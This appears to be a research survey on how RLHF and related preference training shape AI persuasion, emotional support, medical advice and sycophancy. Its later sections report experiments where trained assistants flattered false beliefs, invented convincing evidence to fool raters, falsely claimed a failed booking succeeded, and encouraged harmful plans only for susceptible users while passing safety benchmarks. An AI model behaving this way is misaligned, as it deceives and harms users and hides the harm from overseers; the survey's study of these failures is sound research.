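*Habermolt* (2026) reports that the Habermas Machine did better than human mediators in preference ratings in a large UK study. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and that these statements incorporated dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. The lead is about as narrow as the one over the professional writers in Bai and colleagues' study, but here the judges were the people whose disagreement the statements addressed.

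Their preference is also very close to what the reward model predicts, so the system should do best on this measure. Agreeing to a statement can mean little. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. The system also doesn't inform anyone about the issue. Volpe, a critic, objects to the goal itself, arguing that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Many mediators would probably agree that a signed statement is only part of their job.

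### Training a model to change minds

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this to separate the effect of training from that of model size. Almost 77,000 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement out of 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group.

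To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers gave open models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters the same basic chat training. They then tried two ways of training for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

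| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in pretraining, same chat training | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, open models | 0.3 (not reliable) |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
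| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |

Training by choosing among drafts raised Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training by copying good dialogues had almost no effect, as expected from the argument about selection.

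The experiment used best-of-n sampling, with no reinforcement learning step. The reward model learned from labels of how far people's opinions had moved by the end of the conversation, rather than from preferences, so the experiment is closer to training on outcomes than ordinary RLHF is.

The gain was smaller for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes these models' drafts more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

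The reward model seems to have improved persuasion mainly by selecting replies with more information, which has little to do with a sympathetic manner. The replies it selected contained more checkable claims, and across the whole study, conditions with more claims tended to persuade more. A prompt asking for deep canvassing, a technique based on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse than one telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

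The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning on dialogues, which hadn't made the models more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August 2024 version. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

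The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade more people. A model that makes 22 claims in a conversation gets more of them wrong, and a reward model that predicts only opinion change doesn't penalize the errors. Like the rater with the painkiller question, people who need advice can't tell which of the claims are false.

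### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison with skilled people, although it didn't train any models for persuasion. In its four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either a person or an AI and weren't told which. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini. For political opinions, each system had instructions to argue with information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

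The human side was unusually skilled. One group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 laypeople. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

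| Persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their results rose by a point, which could have been chance.

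Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better. Debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and spent 95 seconds on each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

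The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for. Claude was prompted to explain what a donation achieves. It increased donations by 21 pence per person over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, and people rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers.

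By September 2026 these effects had mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Such short-lived effects would be a poor result for coaching, which aims at lasting change, but political persuasion tends to fade whoever does it.

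These skilled people weren't quite working under normal conditions. They had to type to strangers, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to someone the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor. The study also measures success from the persuader's side, and people who change their mind about a policy haven't necessarily gained anything from the conversation.

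### Practising emotional support on simulated users

Emotional support is closer to what people want from a chat assistant, and several groups have trained for it by replacing the human user with a language model that plays someone in distress. In one method, RLVER (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), the assistant's reward depends on the simulated user's emotional state, which changes during the conversation. A reply that leaves the simulated user feeling understood earns a higher reward than one that irritates it. Unlike standard RLHF, RLVER trains the assistant over a whole conversation.

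Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, compared RLVER with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they used as its starting point. On SentientBench, a test built on the same kind of simulated user as RLVER's training, the score rose from 9 to 47 out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. On EQBench3, which uses role-play and the analysis of transcripts, it rose only from 42.5 to 44.2, and it didn't rise with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On a third test, EMPA, two of the three AI judges scored RLVER lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RLVER seems to have learned to satisfy one kind of simulated user, with little improvement carrying over to the other tests.

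Huang and colleagues think a fixed reward is part of the problem. Someone who has just had a fight with their sister may first need comfort, then help understanding what the fight was about, and only then a plan for calling her. In the researchers' method, CARE, a language model writes a new rubric before every reply. The rubric sets weights for understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them act, and lists specific criteria under each. Another language model then scores the assistant's drafts against the rubric. The researchers trained the model that writes the rubrics on about 1,500 examples and 2,800 pairs of replies, with three people judging each pair.

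In one of their cases, a user is fed up with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The rubric gives a weight of 0.45 to helping the person act, 0.30 to understanding and 0.25 to feelings. The reply earned average scores of 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5 on these, so its reward was:

0.45 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.25

The reply was practical but a bit cold, which lowered its score only slightly because this user mostly wanted the pipe fixed. For a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, the rubric gave the 0.45 weight to feelings.

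After training with these rewards, the same small model scored 91 on SentientBench and 56 on EQBench3. The adaptive rubrics made a large difference. The SentientBench score was 64 with equal weights, 42 with fixed criteria, and 23 with an ordinary reward model that returns a single number. The rubrics matched people's preferences only moderately well. On pairs that the rubric writer had not seen, they gave the reply that people preferred a higher score in 59% of cases and a lower score in 29%, with the rest tied.

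The scores depend heavily on which AI model is the judge. On EMPA, the CARE model scored 96 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also rated the CARE model as less warm than the untrained model, even though the CARE model's overall EQBench3 score was higher.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a blind comparison by 15 people with backgrounds in psychology. Each read 30 unfinished conversations and chose among replies from CARE, RLVER and a third trained model, MICA. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24% of the time. This is good evidence that CARE writes better replies than the other two. None of the replies came from a person or the untrained model, so the test can't show whether CARE does better than a crowdworker, a counsellor or the model before training.

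In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason before it replies. It first identifies the stage of the conversation, then infers the user's feelings from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and then chooses which kind of support to offer. Twenty trained annotators marked such steps as right or wrong and compared the final replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. During reinforcement learning the replies became repetitive, so the researchers cut the reward for any reply too similar to earlier messages or to the model's other drafts. Three human annotators compared PEER's replies with those of three general models in 200 cases and found PEER competitive.

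Neither team tested its model with people who needed support, and the retest of RLVER used only simulated users and outside raters. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would turn to a friend instead, stop replying, or later find that the advice was bad. Wang and colleagues say that their system is not ready for use as a mature emotional support service.

### Expert criteria as medical rewards

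In medical dialogue, rubric rewards have an advantage over laypeople's preferences because doctors can specify things that patients wouldn't know to look for. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, already scores replies against criteria written by doctors.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. A doctor might write a rubric that gives 10 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care, 5 for asking the child's age and 3 for a calm tone, and takes away 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A brisk reply that names the signs and asks the age earns 15 of 18 points, or 0.83. A warm reply that asks the age but leaves out the signs earns 8, or 0.44. Many parents would prefer the warm reply, so preference training might favour it, whereas training on the rubric favours the brisk reply because it names the signs.

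The rubric's weights also determine how much bedside manner the model learns. If tone is worth 3 points out of 18, the model gets little reward for improving it. A general practitioner who thinks that frightened parents don't take in instructions might give tone 8 points, and the same training would then produce a different assistant. Writing the rubric reveals disagreements between experts before training starts, though it doesn't settle them.

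### How much of the skill comes from preference training

PEER shows the effects of separate training steps most clearly, because Wang and colleagues tested their model at each stage. ESC-Eval and SAGE test emotional support using simulated users and AI judges.

| Version | ESC-Eval average | SAGE emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, the starting model | 84.2 | 72.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.0 | 26.0 |
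| After reinforcement learning as well | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| The same, with the penalty for repetition | 88.9 | 85.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model much worse on SAGE. Reinforcement learning then added nearly 48 points, but most of them only repaired that damage, so measuring from the fine-tuned version makes reinforcement learning look far more powerful than it was. Compared with the model that Wang and colleagues started from, reinforcement learning by itself added 1 point, and the full method added about 13. The gain came with a drop in the ESC-Eval safety score, from 98.8 to 91.6.

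Larger starting models seem to gain less from CARE. It raised EQBench3 scores by 6.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 5.1 for a 14-billion-parameter one and 2.9 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The 2.9-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. The best CARE model scored 76 on the test, while GPT-5.5 scored 83 without CARE. Specialised training can make a small model much better at emotional support, but a stronger general model may do better without it.

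These comparisons understate the total contribution of preference training because the developers of the starting models had already trained them to hold a conversation, quite possibly with RLHF. The experiments measure only what a second, specialised round adds. A comparison with a base model would include the effect of the first round, but it would also count the basic ability to answer a message as interpersonal skill.

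Prompting can sometimes work as well as training. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, asking the model for facts helped about as much as choosing replies with a reward model. But a prompt's effect may not last through a long conversation. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions about empathy with adapters, which are small trained add-ons, for different kinds of task. The effect of the instructions faded as the conversation went on, while the adapters kept to the intended level of empathy. The researchers scored this with their own metrics and reward models, so it isn't certain that users would notice the difference. In the real conversations they analysed, users who perceived more empathy were generally more satisfied, but users wanted much less empathy when learning a skill than when handling a distressing situation.

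The results against debaters and canvassers are the hardest to attribute. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that developers' post-training can matter more than a tenfold increase in computing, but OpenAI hasn't said which part of its training changed. Much of the AI's lead in 2026 came from writing long messages quickly, an ability that owes little to RLHF. When limited to human length and speed, it still matched the coached debaters, who changed opinions about twice as much as random laypeople did. That remaining skill could come from any stage of the training or from the researchers' prompt.

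## Training experiments in which assistants learned to please

Human judgements can also train an assistant to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and less when the user disliked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

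Tests of finished assistants can't show which part of the training was responsible, so Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference data and one of the reward models.

### Agreement in the preference data

GPT-4 compared the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs from data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. It used 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply the crowdworker had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

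No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. The crowdworkers mildly preferred agreement but also preferred truth, so the effect on an assistant depends on what happens when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Each agreeing reply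 was the best of 4,096 drafts, so this was a harder test than everyday use.

Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the agreeing replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. The large difference between bare and explained corrections is encouraging for coaching, because a good coach rarely just tells a client they are wrong.

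Optimising for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model reduced how often replies endorsed users' wrong answers or repeated their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased praise and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had also contributed.

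Sharma and colleagues found that the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies when they put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. In another test, they drew 4,096 drafts from a model prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic draft about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

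### How a mild bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes an assistant agree more and when it makes it agree less. Their result follows from the formula for the best possible model under the KL penalty. Suppose that a share p of the starting model's replies to a false claim agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. After training, the share that agree is:

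p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If a model agrees with 20% of false claims and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher than every correction, training with β = 1 raises the share to about 40%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, so solid knowledge offers some protection as long as the optimisation is fairly weak.

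Average scores don't reliably predict whether training will increase or decrease agreement, because exp(r/β) gives extra weight to the highest scores. In a hypothetical case, every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% are so charming that they score 4. Corrections average 1 and agreeing replies average 0.2. If the starting model agrees half the time, gentle training with β at 5 lowers agreement to 46%, but stronger training with β at 1 raises it to 58%. A developer who tested only the gentle version would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery.

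Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Under gentle optimisation, the effect of training depends on the average log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of raters who choose agreement to those who choose correction. Near-unanimous objections to the worst flattery can therefore outweigh mild approval in many other pairs. For example, if 60% of raters favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, each of those pairs contributes 0.41, and if 99% reject it in the tenth, that pair contributes −4.6. The average is slightly negative, so training discourages agreement even though the agreeing reply won nine of the ten pairs.

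Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in publicly available reward models. For many factual questions containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of drafts made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model they compared it with.

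The theory leads to a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for any reply that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with a one-point advantage, this penalty is one point, and the share of agreeing replies stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing among drafts.

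Such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the user is wrong. Both are manageable for trivia questions. In the quarrel at Mum's birthday, nobody in the conversation knows whether the sister behaved badly, and a reply can side with the user simply by leaving out how the evening looked to her. The correction also reduces sycophancy only to the starting model's level, which may already be too high.

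Changing who does the rating might also help. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than using separate raters, because a person who holds a mistaken belief tends to pick the reply that shares it. They haven't tested this conjecture, but it bears on Lambert's open question about who should grade the replies.

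In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families, covering the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final release. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. It therefore seems to come from training for conversation in general, including fine-tuning on examples, rather than from preference training alone. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones.

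Studies of sycophancy don't all measure the same thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of defining sycophancy and found that current research doesn't test how people perceive it. An apology that counts as sycophantic in a benchmark might seem to the user like ordinary politeness.

### Convincing raters without being right

Besides sycophancy, which concerns what a user already believes, an assistant could learn to make its own wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. They applied reinforcement learning to a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choices, and to a DeepSeek-Coder 7B model fine-tuned on correct programs. The reading task used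 either a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The programming reward imitated a hurried human checker by running only the two simplest tests for each program.

Afterwards, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

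| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became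 more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how much RLHF normally causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the stories. The model under training saw only the opening of each story, which wasn't enough to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by sounding correct. In their rerun of the original setup, the model came to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

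They repeated the general reward model's experiment, but gave both models the whole story, used a newer Llama and added a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They didn't rerun the other reading setup, the programming setup or the tests with people. About a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short. They still think optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think Wen and colleagues' numbers are probably much too high for standard RLHF.

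The rerun is reassuring for tasks where the reward model has the information it needs. Personal advice is often closer to the flawed version. The assistant and the rater judging its replies about the quarrel have only the user's account, not the sister's, so an argument that only sounds fair will score as well as one that is fair. Giving the reward model a longer context window wouldn't fix this.

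### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had another language model play the user and rate the replies. They trained the model over several rounds, collecting new ratings each time. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which makes replies with a thumbs-up more probable and replies with a thumbs-down less probable. Like DPO, KTO uses no separate reward model, so it isn't strictly RLHF.

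In the therapy-like conversations, a user described a temptation such as drug use, violence or theft. At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the assistant went from giving sensible advice to supporting the harmful plan. In a travel-booking task, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of travelling after a booking failed, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather.

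Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues next made only a small share of the users gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background given for these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Removing the description of gullibility didn't prevent this, so the assistant could pick up other cues.

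In Siththaranjan and colleagues' college example, the reward model couldn't see who came from a low-income family, so the majority's preference decided the reply for everyone. In this experiment, the conversation contained clues about the user, so the assistant could raise its ratings with the susceptible 2% without lowering them with the other 98%. The same ability would let a well-trained adviser mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it, so whether personalisation helps or harms depends on what each kind of user rewards.

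Average ratings and small random samples can easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of users were gameable and the assistant encouraged all of them and nobody else, 20 conversations in 1,000 would be harmful, and more than a third of random samples of 50 conversations would contain none of them. The average rating would not reveal the harm either, because the harmed users also give a thumbs-up. Standard safety benchmarks missed it too, because they use general-purpose prompts without the cues that trigger the behaviour. The therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even assistants trained only on gameable users often showed no difference on these tests.

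Two precautions helped less than expected. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, which improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful advice. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it led the assistant to discourage the trip in subtler ways instead of lying about the booking. A language model could detect the blatant harm in the therapy conversations, provided it was given conversations with the susceptible users.

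None of this involved real people, and Williams and colleagues chose which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real users would give a thumbs-up to encouragement they later regret. It does show that an assistant can learn to give bad advice even if only a small share of users reward it. Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply and can't tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses. Some of that protection is lost when raters judge their own conversations. Chandna and colleagues are sceptical that standard RLHF misleads its paid raters, but they accept that training on user feedback has caused such trouble in a real product. The problem became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

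### Making a model warmer

Warmth is one of the main things people want from a supportive assistant, but it can come at the expense of accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They used supervised fine-tuning on example replies, without human comparisons of replies or a reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure the effects of RLHF.

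The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on the tasks tested. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that these models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability, such as sadness. A frightened parent who believes that aspirin will bring down a toddler's fever, for example, needs both comfort and a clear correction.

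The training examples weren't supposed to contain new errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions for rewriting the replies. The rewrites had to keep every factual detail and add little, while acknowledging the user's feelings and using caring, informal language, as if to a trusted friend. Models trained on these replies still made more mistakes on other questions. Perhaps they had learned from ordinary human writing that people seldom contradict someone they are comforting, so fine-tuning them to be warm also made them less likely to contradict users.

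If so, RLHF could have a similar effect whenever raters reward a sympathetic tone, even if none of them wants agreement with false beliefs. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because raters who notice a mistake can mark the reply down, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' fine-tuning only trained the model to reproduce the examples. A developer could also score warmth and accuracy separately and require both, for example with a medical rubric.

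### Length and polish

Raters often treat a longer reply as a better one. Lambert compares explanations of RLHF from two versions of Tülu 3. The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs. The version with preference training gave much the same information at roughly twice the length, with numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges. Its reply was longer even though its developers had used a form of DPO designed to control length.

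His explanation is that long, complete answers seem more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and training follows the average taste of many raters. The raters are sometimes right, since a longer answer may contain something useful. But a reward model can keep rewarding length where it adds nothing, as in Gao and colleagues' example. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model optimised for a reward based on Stack Exchange votes wrote long replies of lower quality.

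The habit became common enough that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat assistants, now correct for length. Lambert also describes models that improved a great deal on such tests without a comparable gain in Chatbot Arena or in actual use. Qwen's developers reported that DPO raised the first Qwen models' human preference ratings but lowered their benchmark results.

Preference training doesn't always make assistants verbose. Lambert thinks the Llama 3 chat models were rated highly on Arena partly because they were more succinct and clever than other models of the time. The Olmo 3 team chose a final version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of versions that did best on automatic chat tests. Starling Beta, from 2024, wrote longer replies after preference training, but Lambert thinks the extra length was useful to its raters.

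In coaching, a long response can do harm that isn't apparent from reading it. Someone panicking about a presentation may absorb a single suggestion but miss it in a list of twelve. A complete plan also leaves the client little to work out. A rater comparing two responses at a desk is neither panicking nor being coached, and may reasonably find twelve suggestions more useful than one.

### Asking first and rating later

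Rewarding one reply at a time also discourages questions. Suppose the sister's silence is equally likely to mean that she is angry or that she is busy at work. Advice for the right explanation is worth 10 points to the user, and advice for the wrong one is worth nothing. Vague advice that suits either case is worth 6. Asking what the sister said before she left, and then giving the right advice, is worth 9, because the user has to make a little effort to answer.

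Asking a question is the best choice over the whole conversation, but a rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a page of sensible advice with a single line that hasn't helped yet. If the rater gave the question 3 points and the vague advice 6, to use invented numbers, training would make such questions rarer. Some raters do recognise a good question, and those who have to continue the conversation themselves have more reason to. But a reward for single replies doesn't reflect how much a coach or a doctor depends on questions.

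One remedy is to score a reply by the outcome of the conversation. Both RLVER and Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for persuasion work roughly this way. A reward for advice could give the assistant credit for asking a question that led to a better answer. But the reward would also have to depend on whether the assistant used what it learned. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the assistant sometimes avoided mentioning a failed booking by continuing to ask the user for more details.

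Longer conversations also make training harder and give an assistant more room to steer the person. When Williams and colleagues rewarded exchanges of up to ten steps, training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps did. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

Developers could also wait to collect the rating until the user knows what happened. A traveller who is falsely told that a flight is booked gives a thumbs-up right after reading the message, but would not do so at the airport without a ticket. Late feedback would remove the reward for that lie and for telling a user to wait for an apology that never comes.

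The delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated later replies after deciding. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. The harm from smoking takes several decades to appear, so a rating collected after the first cigarette can't reflect it.

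Real follow-up of that kind is slow, so a developer might have a language model simulate what happened next and ask the rater to judge the advice with that outcome in mind. This takes minutes instead of years, but the training is only as good as the simulator's forecasts. If the simulator writes that the sister called on Sunday whenever the user was patient, raters will give high scores to advice to wait for her call, regardless of what the real sister would have done.

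## Blind ratings of written replies

In most comparisons between chat assistants and people, a person and an assistant answer the same written question, and judges rate both replies without knowing the source. Blind ratings are easy to collect, and they keep the judges' opinions about AI out of the result as long as the judges can't guess which reply is which. But the judges' task is very close to what labellers do in preference training, so an assistant trained with RLHF has in effect been trained for the test, as Bai and colleagues' model had been before it was compared with the professional writers.

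RLHF is therefore a plausible reason for the assistants' good results, but none of these studies isolates its effect, because the researchers tested only finished models.

### Forum doctors against ChatGPT

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) established the design that later studies followed. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. Each question already had a reply from a verified physician. In December 2022 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and removed phrases that would reveal the source. Three members of a team of five health professionals read each pair of replies in random order, chose the better one and rated both. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's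 reply in 78.6% of their 585 judgements.

| Judges' ratings | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of information, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Average empathy, out of 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Replies rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The judges didn't always prefer the reply whose information they rated higher. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician replied with a bare list of danger signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The judges rated this reply higher than ChatGPT's for quality (4.67 to 4.33) but lower for empathy (2.33 to 4.67), and all three preferred ChatGPT's.

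For a cough that had lasted three or four weeks, two of the three judges preferred the physician's reply, although ChatGPT's had slightly higher average scores for quality and empathy. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider. The physician suggested that a cough that is worse at night might be mild asthma, and that an inhaler could be worth trying. The physician's reply was curt, but its specific idea about the cause apparently made up for that.

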